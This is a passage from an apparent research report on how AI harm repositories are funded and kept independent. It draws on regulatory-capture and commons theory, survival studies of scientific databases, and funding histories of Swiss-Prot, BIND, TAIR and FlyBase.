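Stigler's theory applies most directly to a repository that a government runs or that depends on compulsory reports. A nonprofit steward can't force anyone to do anything, but an industry can still reward it. Stigler suspected that industries rewarded politicians largely through ordinary business, such as by sending clients to a legislator's law firm. An AI company could likewise hire a repository's board member as a consultant without donating to the repository, and a published list of donors wouldn't reveal this.

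He thought lecturing regulators about serving the public was pointless, and that the way to change their behaviour was to change who supported them politically and reward them for something other than their services to the industry. For a harm repository, this would mean that an editor's salary and next contract shouldn't depend on the goodwill of companies that appear in its records.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found, for example, that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where railway journeys were longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long railway journeys may have been less densely populated, which would make heavy trucks less dangerous. They add that the theory is hard to reconcile with the later deregulation of American airlines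 and trucking, and with environmental rules that industry opposed. They also note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though scholars now routinely cite it on that subject.

An essay in ProMarket rejects Stigler's rule altogether, arguing that regulators' beliefs about the consequences of their decisions, and the information they find credible, nearly always matter. A developer could likewise influence a repository through the information it provides, which limits on donations wouldn't prevent. After an AI system fails, the developer often has the only detailed logs. An editor who has never taken money from the company may sincerely adopt its explanation because nobody else can offer a better one.

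### How dependence gives a funder power

Olson and Stigler explain who has a reason to seek influence. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) help to explain when an organisation has to heed outsiders, arguing in *The External Control of Organizations* that outsiders can constrain an organisation by controlling resources it needs. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, three things determine how dependent an organisation is: how important the resource is, how much discretion its supplier has over it, and how few suppliers there are.

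The size of a payment only partly shows how much power a funder or supplier has over a repository. A news feed might cost only 5% of the repository's budget, but if the repository's software can't find incidents without the feed and no other supplier offers one, the supplier could stop the whole operation. A foundation that pays 40% of the budget under a binding five-year contract may have less power than a sponsor that pays 20% and can leave next month.

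Having many funders helps protect a repository's independence only if they want different things. Suppose eight AI developers each provide 5% of a repository's income. If all eight dislike a proposed rule on chatbot harms, the steward risks losing 40% of that income by adopting it. Replacing four of the developers with hospitals and consumer groups would reduce that risk without changing the number of funders or the size of each payment.

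A funder can also depend on the repository it funds. A compliance firm that builds alerts on incident data would have to rebuild its product if it broke with the repository, so its threat to leave is weaker than that of a company that sponsors the repository only for publicity. But this may not help the steward if the data are free to download, because the firm could stop paying and keep using them.

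These ideas help identify which contracts and suppliers to examine, but they make few precise predictions. For example, knowing that a funder supplies 40% of a budget doesn't show whether the funder has asked for anything or whether the steward agreed. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discusses the concern that the theory has become little more than an "appealing metaphor", and cites Pfeffer's own introduction to a later edition of the book.

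### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that disappoints them by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. A funder's complaints carry more weight because it can also leave. A steward, for example, will listen more carefully to a complaint about an incident title if the person complaining can withdraw $400,000.

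Ordinary readers' threat to leave is much weaker. If a student stops using a free repository because its entries seem too favorable to one company, the steward loses no income and may not notice. People named as harmed can't usefully leave either, because their records stay in the database.

A company named in a record also can't remove itself by leaving. It can complain, send evidence or threaten to sue, and if it becomes a funder, it can also withdraw its funding. This is one reason to be careful about sponsorship from named companies, even when the contract gives them no say over content.

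Hirschman later wrote that he had underrated complaining, because he had generally assumed that complaining takes effort and leaving does not. Some people find it rewarding to argue about something they care about. That would help a repository, since volunteers might challenge its decisions for years without pay, but a company can pay lawyers to be just as persistent.

Complaints also depend on whether people have alternatives. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, developed a model in which customers are more likely to complain in markets with few competitors, and tested it on tweets to large American airlines. A repository with no close rival might likewise hear more complaints from its users. But the comparison is loose, because airline passengers are paying customers whose future business is valuable.

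The right to copy the records and continue them elsewhere makes leaving a more serious option for users, because they can start a rival repository. This should make a steward more careful, but it can also backfire, since the people who care most about accuracy are likely to leave first. The original repository would then lose its best critics but keep its name and sponsors.

### Could a repository survive losing its largest funder?

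A simple calculation can show whether a repository has enough money to survive the loss of its largest funder. It is an illustration, with no claim to predict how real repositories behave. Let B be the repository's yearly income, s the largest funder's share of it, M the minimum yearly cost of keeping the repository running, and R its reserves. If the steward needs T years to find new money, the repository survives when:

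(1 − s)B + R/T ≥ M

The first part is what the other funders still pay each year. The second is the most the steward can draw from its reserves each year without running out too soon. Suppose B is $1 million, M is $700,000 and R is $300,000.

| What happens | Years to find new money | Available each year | Enough for $700,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder with a 40% share leaves | 2 | $600,000 + $150,000 = $750,000 | Yes |
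| A funder with a 40% share leaves | 4 | $600,000 + $75,000 = $675,000 | No |
| A funder with a 60% share leaves | 2 | $400,000 + $150,000 = $550,000 | No |
| A funder with a 40% share leaves and half the remaining income follows | 2 | $300,000 + $150,000 = $450,000 | No |

With two years to find new money, this repository could survive losing a funder that provides up to 45% of its funding. In the four-year case, it falls $100,000 short each year, so its reserves run out after three years.

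The last row matters because funders respond to each other's decisions. Olson argued that when one member of a small group stops paying, the others face noticeably higher costs and may stop too, whereas in a large group nobody notices. One departure is therefore more likely to lead to others at a repository with six sponsors than at one with 6,000 small donors.

The calculation works only if the remaining income is core funding, meaning money to keep the repository running. If $200,000 of the remaining $600,000 in the first row is a grant for building a new search tool, only $400,000 is available and the repository fails. Donated work must also be counted, as both income and a cost, at what it would cost to replace. Otherwise, a repository whose sponsor supplies all its engineers would appear not to need that sponsor.

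Even an accurate result doesn't measure the influence a funder exerts without leaving. Suppose two repositories both have the finances in the first row. The largest funder of one never comments on the records, while the largest funder of the other regularly asks for milder titles and gets them. B, s, M, R and T are the same for both repositories because no funder leaves.

A repository that could survive a dispute with a funder may still choose to avoid one. In the first row, the steward would have to cut spending from $1 million to $750,000 and use up all its reserves within two years. Its director might prefer changing a few titles to dismissing colleagues. A government could also have a lot of influence without paying anything, for example by supplying the incident reports.

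### Ostrom's rules for a shared resource

Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles that the long-lasting ones had in common. These cases show that people can sometimes look after a shared resource without a private owner or a government in charge.

| Principle | In a fishery or irrigation system | In an AI harm repository |
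|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may fish and where | Useful for deciding who may edit, harmful if it limits who may read |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Farmers who take more water do more repairs | Heavy commercial users could pay more |
| A say for people whom the rules affect | Fishers help to set the season | Companies in the records are affected too and may want weaker rules |
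| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Farmers check each other's water use | A public history of edits, with outside audits |
| Penalties that start small | A warning comes before a fine | Editors warn people who send false reports before blocking them |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A local meeting hears both sides | Companies and people harmed can both appeal against an entry |
| Freedom to organise | The government respects the fishers' rules | Officials don't rewrite records |
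| Layers of organisation in large systems | Village groups belong to a group for the whole river | Medical and transport repositories use a common format |

The main difference from incident records is that fish and water run out. If one boat takes too many fish, the others catch fewer, so the fishers need to limit each other. A million people can read the same incident record, and more readers usually make it more useful. Strict boundaries on who can read it would exclude people who could use it, just as a fee would.

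A repository's editing time and server capacity are limited, however. A company that sent 5,000 trivial reports about a rival could delay everyone else's, much as one farmer can drain a canal. Ostrom's principles on monitoring and penalties fit this problem well. A steward could limit how many reports each sender may submit per week without restricting who reads the results.

Her principle on giving affected people a say is harder to apply. Fishers use the same waters for years, know each other and suffer if the fish disappear, so they have good reason to make the rules work. Someone harmed by a chatbot may deal with a repository once, or never learn that it exists. A large AI developer may appear in it every month and can send a lawyer to every meeting, so an open vote on the entry rules would tend to favour the developer.

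The steward could reserve places for consumer groups or patients' organisations. But somebody would have to choose them, and a patients' group might know little about people denied housing by an automated system. The steward could also let companies correct facts about their own incidents but not decide whether an event counts as one.

### The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure

The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI) address shared digital services more directly. They are commitments for organisations that run services such as registries of research papers and datasets. In *Comments on Proposed POSI 2.0 Revisions*, Bilder (2025), who co-wrote the original 2015 version, calls them a "Ulysses Pact", a promise people make in advance because they expect to be tempted later. One temptation he has in mind is enclosing the commons for commercial gain.

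The current version, POSI (2025), has 20 principles in three groups:

- Governance: cover the whole research community; have a board that stakeholders make up; let any relevant group take part; publish how governance works; don't lobby to protect the organisation's own position; write a "living will" for closure or transfer; and regularly check whether the service is still needed.
- Sustainability: publish detailed finances and operating policies; use temporary money only for temporary work; aim for a surplus; set a policy on reserves; take only income that fits the mission; earn it from services rather than data; plan for the use of volunteers; and reduce dependence on a few individuals.
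- Insurance: make the software open source; make data as open as law and ethics allow; put copies in an outside archive; promise not to use patents against people who copy the service; and use open standards.

According to the Barcelona Declaration's *From principles to practice* (2026), the 2025 revision separates governance more clearly from operations and strengthens the language on planning for sustainability.

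Many of the principles suit a harm repository. The policy on reserves should set a minimum and a maximum and cover the cost of an orderly closure or transfer, which helps the steward choose R in the survival calculation. The rule on temporary money discourages paying permanent editors from a two-year grant. The outside archive and open-source software support the right to copy and continue, and planning for departures would help a repository that relies on one main editor.

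The AIID offers its sponsors guaranteed access and early access to its data. Guaranteed access would pass POSI's rule on selling services rather than data, because POSI lists agreements that guarantee a certain quality of data feed among the acceptable sources of income. Early access is harder to reconcile with the rule, because until the public release the sponsor is paying for the data itself.

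Other principles fit harm repositories less well. POSI says that any relevant group should be welcome to take part and that the board should come from the stakeholder community. Publishers and libraries may disagree about the fees for a registry of research papers, but both want it to identify papers correctly. In a harm repository, some of the stakeholders are companies that would benefit if it recorded their failures badly. Without a rule on conflicts of interest, following the principle could put those companies on the board.

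Openness can also hurt the people in the records. Suppose a woman asks a repository to remove her name from an incident involving fake sexual images. The steward can delete it from the site but not from copies that others have downloaded. POSI allows for privacy law and calls for a clear policy on sensitive data, including when another organisation takes over. A harm repository could publish the event without the name and keep any private evidence in a separate, restricted file. A successor with only the public copy could continue the list of incidents but couldn't recheck every decision.

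The most important gap is that none of the 20 principles limits how much one funder may provide or bars a funder from commenting on records about itself. The rule that income should fit the mission comes closest to limiting funders' influence, but each organisation can interpret it differently. A repository could publish its accounts, release all its code and still give milder titles to records of its main sponsor's failures.

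Organisations that adopt POSI also tend to judge their own compliance. Eve (2023), in *Rules vs. Principles in POSI*, welcomes these self-audits but stresses that the rules need interpretation. DataCite, which maintains identifiers for research data, published its first self-assessment in 2021 and a new one after the 2025 revision (DataCite, 2026). Outsiders can easily check some answers, such as whether the code is public or the accounts are online. They would find it much harder to check whether a board balances its members' interests, the question that matters most when some of those members appear in the records.

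## How long scientific databases survive and who pays for them

Economic theory explains why shared records are hard to fund, but not how often they close. AI harm repositories are still too few and too young to estimate a closure rate from. The AI Incident Database (AIID), for example, has been public only since 2020. Biologists have been putting databases online since the early 1990s, and several researchers have checked how many survive.

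### How many databases last

Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015), in *Longevity of Biological Databases*, followed 326 biology databases over 18 years. By the end, more than 60% were defunct, a further 14% were archives that nobody updated, and about a quarter were still maintained.

*25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker, 2018) reports a similar result from a different sample. Heidi Imker, who runs the research data service at the University of Illinois library, identified 1,727 databases that first appeared in the annual database issues of the journal Nucleic Acids Research between 1991 and 2016. She then tried the web addresses of nearly all of them. Of those that first appeared between 1991 and 2001, 39.5% still worked in early 2017. In Attwood's sample, just under 40% were alive or archived after 18 years.

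Imker's count is more trustworthy than a survey of databases that exist today because it starts from old articles. The journal also keeps an online list, but its editors remove dead databases every year, so nearly all the databases in a sample of that list would be alive.

Among databases that appeared after 2001, availability fell by 3.8% for each year of age. If that means percentage points, about 81% still worked after five years, 62% after ten and 43% after fifteen. In the most-cited quarter, 80% of databases still worked, compared with 44% in the least-cited quarter. This doesn't prove that popularity keeps a database online, because a database that went offline early has had less time to collect citations.

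These databases also had advantages that others lack. The journal's editors favoured resources they expected to last. In 2009 they also warned that senior researchers who neglected a database could lose the right to publish new ones in the journal, a penalty that stewards of AI harm repositories do not face.

*The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* (Dowding, Dunne and colleagues, 2026) found much shorter lives among 118 open databases on fossils and related earth science. The sample excluded databases belonging to government bodies or state-funded museums. Nearly half became inactive within five years, which is also a common length for a large research grant. Closures peaked at about 5, 15 and 25 years. The researchers link these peaks to grant cycles, which is plausible, but five-year grants alone should also produce peaks at 10 and 20 years.

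Few of the databases last more than 15 years, but the paper's figures for longer periods are less certain. About 85% last less than 15 years according to the abstract, while according to the main text, fewer than 15% last ten years and only 5% last more than 15.

Part of the gap between the two fields comes from how survival is defined. A website can stay online for years after its last update. It would count as available under Imker's test, but Dowding and colleagues would usually treat it as inactive from the date of that update.

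Smaller checks have also found many defunct databases. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions*, a review of resources used in drug research, found 26 of 79 completely unavailable. *Towards a catalogue of biodiversity databases* started with an index of 600 and could use only 266, of which 139 were up to date in 2017. Some of the other 334 worked but held nothing relevant.

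### Why repositories close and what happens to their data

*Disappearing repositories* (Strecker, Pampel and colleagues, 2023) reports a far lower figure, based on closures in re3data, an international registry of research data repositories. Of its 3,069 repositories, 191 had closed, or 6.2%. But the registry includes repositories that had only just opened, and it has few records of closures before its launch in 2012. The researchers also counted a neglected repository as open if its data were still accessible and its website had no closure notice.

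The closed repositories had lasted a median of 12 years. That figure leaves out the 94% of repositories that hadn't closed, so it isn't a repository's life expectancy.

For 120 of the 191, the researchers found no public explanation. The other 71 gave these reasons, and a few gave more than one:

| Reason for closing | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The host reorganised, or considered the repository's mission complete | 37 |
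| Funding ended | 27 |
| Hardware or software problems | 5 |
| Hacking or another security incident | 2 |
| The data had become obsolete | 1 |

Lack of money was therefore not the most common reason given for closure, although "reorganisation" can mean a budget cut. A repository inside a large organisation, such as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, could close because a new director had other priorities, even if the organisation could easily afford to keep it running.

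Of the closed repositories, 44% had passed their data to another repository and 12% still offered limited access themselves. For 47%, the researchers found neither, so the data may be lost. Promises to preserve data were a weak safeguard. One repository earned a formal certificate after committing to preserve its data permanently, but five years later it closed without naming a successor, and its links no longer work. In three cases, the repository that took over the data later closed too.

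Copies held by outsiders offer better protection. Dowding and colleagues report that after a cyberattack on Berlin's natural history museum cut off a database of marine microfossils, the database's users began helping to rebuild it from versions stored elsewhere. Rebuilding the AIID this way would be far easier than rebuilding the OECD's monitor, which has no bulk download.

### Who pays for the survivors

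Imker later examined who had paid for the databases that lasted, starting with the 105 in her census that had been available for more than 15 years. When she rechecked them in March 2018, 12 (11%) had gone in little more than a year. Her census had suggested that losses level off among older databases, but this second check gives little reason to think a database is safe once it reaches 15 years.

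She then removed another 26 that had no article in the journal five or more years after their first, because she needed to see who was funding a database well into its life, rather than who had paid to create it. This left 67 databases, 63 of which had at least one named funder. The categories below overlap.

| Funders named in the latest article | Databases | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments only | 34 | 54.0% |
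| One funder of any kind | 24 | 38.1% |
| No government | 4 | 6.3% |
| Philanthropy only | 2 | 3.2% |

Government bodies funded 20 of the 24 databases with only one named funder. Nine of the 89 funders accounted for almost half of all funder mentions, and the US National Institutes of Health alone supported 29 databases. Management was more spread out than funding. Universities ran 27 of the 67 databases, but no university ran more than two.

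These figures cover only the databases that survived, so they don't show why those databases survived. If governments had also been the only funders of 54% of the databases that died, government money would have made no difference. Only two survivors were funded by philanthropy alone, which could mean that philanthropic funding tends to run out or that few biology databases ever relied on it. Settling either question would require the same funding information for the databases that died.

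Acknowledgements are also a poor guide to dependence because they don't show how much each funder gave. A database with three named funders may get 95% of its money from one of them. Some acknowledgements also leave out sources of support. A database with one named funder may get free servers and staff from its university, and the article on KEGG, a database of genes and biochemical pathways, credited only governments although others also paid. The 38.1% is therefore only a rough estimate of single-sponsor dependence.

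Most of the surviving databases that Attwood, Agit and Ellis examined were important to their institution's main work and had core funding from it. This may be partly because institutions adopted databases that had already succeeded. Such close ties also present a problem for a harm repository, because a host that considers the repository central to its mission has more reason both to keep funding it and to care what is in its records.

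A database can survive for decades with one main funder. According to *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a history of a yeast genetics resource, the same US agency has funded the resource continuously for 32 years. But few stewards can count on such lasting support. Imker cites a survey of more than 200 database providers in which over 90% had less than three years of secured funding. Even well-supported services have to keep applying for funding. Issues in Science and Technology's *Who Will Keep Research Data Infrastructure Open and Running?* (2026) cites a count of 641 awards to 54 open research services between 2001 and 2024, an average of about 12 each.

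### What repository managers told the OECD

The OECD's *Business models for sustainable research data repositories* (2017) gives the most detailed account of income, covering 48 repositories. Its summary, reprinted by the research blog beSpacific, describes structured interviews with managers in 18 countries. About half of the repositories had more than one source of income.

The Digital Repository of Ireland, whose director belonged to the study's expert group, sets out the recommendations in *OECD Report on Business Models for Sustainable Data Repositories* (2017). The group regarded project funding as a good way to create a repository and test whether anyone needs it. Once people rely on the repository, it usually needs a different source of money. The group found that funders didn't yet distinguish well between these two stages.

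It also described the drawbacks of the main kinds of operating income. Some of them would be worse for a harm repository.

| Source of income | Drawback for research repositories | Effect on an AI harm repository |
|---|---|---|
| A regular public budget | Competes with research and other infrastructure | The government that pays may appear in the records |
| The host institution | People who don't understand the repository's value may decide its budget | The host may want to avoid disputes with companies |
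| Fees for depositing data | Work mainly where rules require researchers to deposit | People would have to pay to report harm |
| Fees for access | Limit reuse | Journalists and people harmed may lose access |

The group recommended tying a repository's income to whatever drives its costs. For example, if the AIID charged heavy commercial users for a faster connection, that income would grow with download traffic, whereas a fixed grant would not.

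The researchers interviewed managers of existing repositories, so they heard little from people whose repositories had failed. The study's recommendations are informed judgements about what should work, and the researchers didn't test whether repositories that followed them lasted longer.

### What happened when US funding became less certain

Most of the survival figures come from years when the US government funded biology fairly dependably. In 2025 the Global Biodata Coalition reported in *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* that 32 of the 52 databases it considers most important to the life sciences received US federal money. It estimated that this money was the main or critical source of funding for 26 of the 52.

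US policy changes that year also affected databases outside the United States, partly because of new restrictions on passing grant money to partners abroad. Some database operators asked for donations, introduced fees or stopped updating their records to save money. Private funders were not replacing all of this support. *The missing link in FAIR data policy* (2026) reports that the Wellcome Trust, a large British foundation, had ended its competitive funding for biology databases.

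Imker (2025), in *Sustainability During Instability*, interviewed people at nine long-lived databases that had received US federal support and checked their accounts against documents. Interviewees expected higher barriers to using data, a loss of specialists and missed research opportunities. Some effects had already begun, including sudden cuts, stiffer competition for grants and staff time diverted from the databases to fundraising. One of the nine, the Biodiversity Heritage Library, lost its administrative host when the Smithsonian Institution withdrew after more than 20 years.

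Nine databases are too few to estimate a closure rate, and much of what the interviewees described was a forecast. They were also seeking funding at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the damage. Two of the databases were kept anonymous on request, which makes their accounts harder for outsiders to check. But the study captures how a database can lose much of its capacity while its website still works, which testing web addresses can't detect.

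In *Sustaining Critical Life Science Resources* (2025), Imker told the University of Illinois Library that volunteers who rescue data can't fully replace the expertise and user support that come with it. A rescued copy of a harm repository would also lack its editors' knowledge of past decisions.

Funders have done little to plan for closures. *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals* (2025) describes a US health institute shutting down a group of databases within a few months, and reports no known funder guidelines for closing a database and no official home for defunct ones. The US National Science Foundation's geoinformatics programme takes a more careful approach. According to Dowding and colleagues, it gives a new resource three years to build up, up to ten years of main support through repeated competitions, and three years to wind down.

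### What a new repository can infer about its odds

Reported survival rates for databases differ most by field (biology or palaeontology) and by measure (whether the website still opens or someone still maintains the database). A new repository can use the higher rates as an optimistic guide and the lower rates as a pessimistic one.

| Years since launch | Biology databases still online, from Imker's trend | Palaeontology databases still active, from Dowding and colleagues |
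|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 81% | Just over half |
| 10 | About 62% | Less than 15% |
| 15 | About 43% | 5% to 15% |

The biology column slightly overstates survival because some databases had existed for years before the journal first described them, so Imker's count missed those that closed early. The palaeontology column may understate survival, since a database founded in 2018 could not yet have lasted ten years.

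A repository that has already survived for a while has better prospects than these figures suggest. The AIID has been public for six years. On Imker's trend, about 77% of databases still work at that age and 39% at 16, so a six-year-old database has roughly an even chance of being online ten years later. Its chance of still receiving new records is probably lower, because about a third of the databases still reachable in Attwood's sample no longer received updates.

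An outdated collection of gene sequences can still be useful, because the genes haven't changed much. An AI harm repository that stopped adding records in 2023 would be of little help to someone choosing an AI system in 2026. The pessimistic column is therefore more relevant to AI harm repositories, at least those that depend on grants and have no permanent host.

Harm repositories also differ from biology databases, which makes any estimate uncertain. Biologists use their databases every day, sit on the committees that award grants and can protest when one is in danger. People harmed by AI are rarely organised enough to do the same, and some AI developers may prefer a harm repository to close. But incident records are mostly text and cost little to store, so a small team could keep a basic version running through a bad year for funding.

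None of these studies measured whether the surviving databases remained accurate or independent, so these odds cover survival but not credibility.

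## Scientific databases that had to replace a lost grant

The histories of a few well-known biology databases give some idea of where a database finds new money and what its users give up in return, which closure rates don't show. Several of these databases got into trouble when a national funder stopped paying for a service that scientists all over the world used.

### How Swiss-Prot sold licences and became free again

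Swiss-Prot is a protein database in which experts check and annotate every entry. Amos Bairoch started it in Geneva in 1986. In his memoir, *Serendipity in bioinformatics, the tribulations of a Swiss bioinformatician through exciting times!* (2000), Bairoch recalls that the database had no real funding of its own until 1993, when the Swiss National Science Foundation paid for four positions. The foundation then decided that an international database shouldn't use money reserved for national projects and pointed him to the European Union.

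In April 1996, the EU rejected Bairoch's proposal for funding Swiss-Prot, although the scientific reviewers had liked it. According to Swiss-Prot's public appeal (1996), this happened because officials thought the money was for new features and didn't realise that existing work would stop without it. In his memoir, Bairoch instead blames an EU rule that such grants could only add to local funding. Switzerland had money for its share but couldn't release it unless the EU approved the project. Meanwhile, the EU funded other projects that depended on Swiss-Prot.

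With two months of salaries left, Bairoch announced on 10 May that the database would disappear on 30 June. More than 2,500 messages of support arrived, and the canton of Geneva agreed to pay until the end of the year. Companies were slower to help, although about a quarter of American visits to the database's website came from commercial addresses. A June update from Swiss-Prot (1996) lists only one company gift, $20,000 from Millennium Pharmaceuticals, while the core work in Geneva cost just under $500,000 a year.

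Bairoch and four colleagues founded the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics in 1998 to give the database a permanent home. Swiss law let the federal government pay at most half of the institute's budget, so SIB needed other income. From September 1998, companies had to buy a yearly licence, priced by their number of users. A new firm, GeneBio, sold the licences and returned up to 75% of the income. By November 1999, 120 major companies had signed up.

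Swiss-Prot's website and downloads stayed open to everybody, and its managers trusted companies to pay. But its licensing notice required websites that redistributed the database to hand over their access logs at least twice a year, so that GeneBio could find companies that hadn't paid. Users could not alter the entries, and they needed permission to put the whole database inside another one. The last release before the change stayed in the public domain, so outsiders could freely continue from that version, but not from anything newer.

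The new income helped pay for more annotators, and by late 1999 more than 60 people worked on Swiss-Prot. Bairoch writes that the team refused to lower its editorial standards, and the team kept computer-annotated entries in a separate collection called TrEMBL. It also began adding information on proteins used as drugs. This suited the pharmaceutical companies that bought licences, although Bairoch doesn't give that as the reason.

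Companies regained free access only after a larger funder stepped in. In October 2002 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $15 million over three years to combine Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL and an American protein database into one resource, UniProt. *Funding for Global Protein Database Will Create One Reliable Resource* (2002), from NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute, promised free access because the public was paying. All the files were open to companies from January 2005, according to a copyright notice in the copy of UniProt at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

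People took longer to regain the full right to copy and continue UniProt. Creative Commons' *World's largest protein database under CC BY-ND* (2006) announced a licence that let people share the database but not distribute modified versions. UniProt's current licence allows both.

UniProt's main weakness is now its reliance on US funding. HigherGov, which tracks US government awards, lists $48 million in NIH funding for UniProt between September 2014 and May 2026, or about $4.1 million a year. The recipient is the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, and most of the work takes place in Britain. A future US government could decide, as the Swiss foundation did in the 1990s, that national money shouldn't pay for an international database.

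### How BIND passed into private hands

The Biomolecular Interaction Network Database (BIND) recorded which molecules interact in living cells. In 2003 the Toronto project behind it raised $17.3 million from Canadian governments and $7.8 million from the private sector. By 2005 it had 68 staff, and 77 journals had agreed to print BIND's reference numbers in their articles, according to Nature Biotechnology's *In it for the long haul* (2006).

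BIND's leader, Chris Hogue, then asked for another $20.8 million over four years. Genome Canada, a public funder, refused, citing problems with the project's management, budget and financial plan. Hogue said the real obstacle was a rule requiring him to find matching funds elsewhere. The most likely source, the government of Ontario, was reorganising its research funding and declined. Only about 7% of BIND's users were in Canada, so Canadian taxpayers had little reason to rescue it.

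Hogue dismissed half the staff. A plan for the project's Singapore branch to take over collapsed in November 2005, and all work on new records stopped. The rights then went to Unleashed Informatics, a start-up with little more than $1 million in initial funding.

The start-up kept a free edition and added a paid one. In March 2007 the information company Thomson bought the start-up and promised to keep free versions for people who had already registered, but *Thomson buys publicly-funded OA database* (2007) notes that Thomson didn't say whether new users could join. BIND's website offered no bulk download, according to Bader Lab's *BIND To PSI-MI 2.5 Translation*. By March 2022, RRID, a registry of research resources, listed BIND as no longer in service.

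By then, the Bader Lab had converted BIND's records into a standard format and put them in the public domain. It also found errors in the data, some of which remained on Thomson's site. The lab's copy preserved the existing records, but the lab didn't plan to create new ones.

BIND was hard to rescue because large grants had let it grow to a size that only another large grant could support. Hogue requested $5.2 million a year. Swiss-Prot's core work in Geneva cost less than a tenth of that in 1996, an amount a canton could cover at two weeks' notice.

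### How TAIR's users came to pay

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) collects findings about a small plant that biologists use as a reference for other plants. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for nearly all of it from 1999. In 2009 TAIR's staff learned that the NSF would reduce the grant each year and end it in 2013. The grant had once been worth $1.6 million a year, according to Bob Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price*.

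TAIR first tried corporate sponsorship, as the AI Incident Database is doing now. The agricultural companies Dow AgroSciences and Syngenta were among the first to join, according to TAIR's *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions*, but the programme ended in 2013. Drawing on that experience, TAIR staff members Reiser, Berardini and colleagues (2016) argue in *Sustainable funding for biocuration* that voluntary payments always bring in less than compulsory ones and penalise the organisations that pay.

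The NSF still funded work on the plant. With a British funder, it paid for Araport, a new web portal that took many of its gene names and descriptions from TAIR. Public money was therefore available for the new portal but not for the TAIR editors whose work it displayed.

TAIR's four remaining staff members founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging companies in 2013 and academics in 2014. Subscribers see new data immediately, and most of it becomes free to everyone after a year. Universities pay according to how much they use TAIR, and companies pay according to their revenue.

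Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, a little over half of the old grant at its height. Reiser and colleagues report that this was enough to keep adding findings at the same rate and to repair neglected software. In August 2015 the income came from four groups:

| Subscribers | Share of income |
|---|---|
| Universities and other nonprofit institutions | 55% |
| Governments buying access for a whole country | 27% |
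| Companies | 16% |
| Individuals | 2% |

The database did not depend heavily on any single university, and 98% of academic institutions renewed their subscriptions. But subscribers in China and the United States together supplied 61% of its income from institutions and governments, so a policy change in either country could still hurt its finances.

The fees seem to have had little effect on overall use. TAIR had 401,471 visits in about two months of autumn 2013 and 392,242 in the same period of 2015, a fall of 2%, while the number of pages viewed rose. The number of researchers who sent in annotations also rose, from 97 in the year before academic subscriptions began to 123 in the year after. These figures don't show who stopped using TAIR because they couldn't pay. The people who reported them had also founded Phoenix and were offering its subscription system to other databases, so they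 had an interest in showing that it worked.

TAIR now gives readers without a subscription only limited access to new material. It charges for its gene pages and many of its tools, but researchers who link a personal identifier get 50 free units of use a year. Teachers can request free access for their classes, and institutions in poorer countries and historically Black and tribal colleges in the United States can also request free access. Subscribers may not share the newest files, but the files TAIR releases publicly after a delay carry an open licence. Its 43rd public release covered data up to June 2024.

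TAIR's *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024) describes the database as thriving, with weekly additions, a rebuilt website and a leading role in a new annotation of the plant's genome. But Phoenix, which runs the database, had a deficit in 2022, with revenue of $1.9 million and expenses of $2.1 million, according to Intellispect's *Phoenix Bioinformatics Corporation*. That leaves little room for losing a large subscriber, though one deficit doesn't mean the model is failing.

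### Free to read, but not to download

When funding fell for KEGG, a database of genes and biochemical pathways, its managers began charging academics a subscription to download the data in bulk but still let them browse it for free. Companies had to pay for both. Reiser and colleagues report that new grants in 2014 covered about a third of KEGG's running costs, and that subscriptions had to cover the rest.

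Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of human genes and inherited disorders, is free to read online. Johns Hopkins University, which runs it, asks readers for donations and charges companies for licences to the data. These payments haven't replaced public funding, and OMIM was one of the nine federally supported databases in *Sustainability During Instability*.

### How FlyBase lost its grant through its host

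FlyBase collects what scientists know about fruit fly genes. It has served more than 4,000 laboratories, according to The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team*. One NIH institute had funded it since 1992 through a grant to Harvard University. The latest award was worth $2.1 million in 2024 and was due to run until January 2029, according to AI Analytics' *FlyBase*.

In May 2025 the NIH terminated all its grants to Harvard. FlyBase's teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge also lost their funding, which came through Harvard. The decision applied to the whole university, so FlyBase could not have prevented the loss by doing better work or attracting more users.

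Each site then had to look for its own replacement, with very different results:

- **Harvard:** staff learned on 11 August that their jobs would end on 12 October.
- **New Mexico:** the team laid off its curator, the person who added findings from new papers.
- **Indiana:** a professor's reserve funds and extra NIH money for a related fly collection covered a year. The team also raised about $75,000, according to The Harvard Crimson.
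- **Cambridge:** European fly researchers, the university and the Wellcome Trust provided enough for one to two years.

By October, gifts from individuals, scientific bodies and foundations had secured another year of operation, according to FlyBase (2025). In March 2026 the NIH restored the grant for the American teams but not for Cambridge. FlyBase (2026) now asks fly laboratories for yearly contributions to pay the Cambridge curators and warns that without this money the database will no longer be updated. FlyBase was still issuing releases in June.

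If 4,000 laboratories split the original $2.1 million equally, each would pay about $530 a year. Many could probably afford that, but they can use FlyBase whether or not they pay. Other databases also depend on FlyBase. Virtual Fly Brain, a database of fly neuroscience, says in *FlyBase Funding* (2026) that many of its features rely on FlyBase's work.

The partial rescue protected the website better than the editing, since the curators in Cambridge still have no secure source of pay.

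### Why the Protein Data Bank is harder to close

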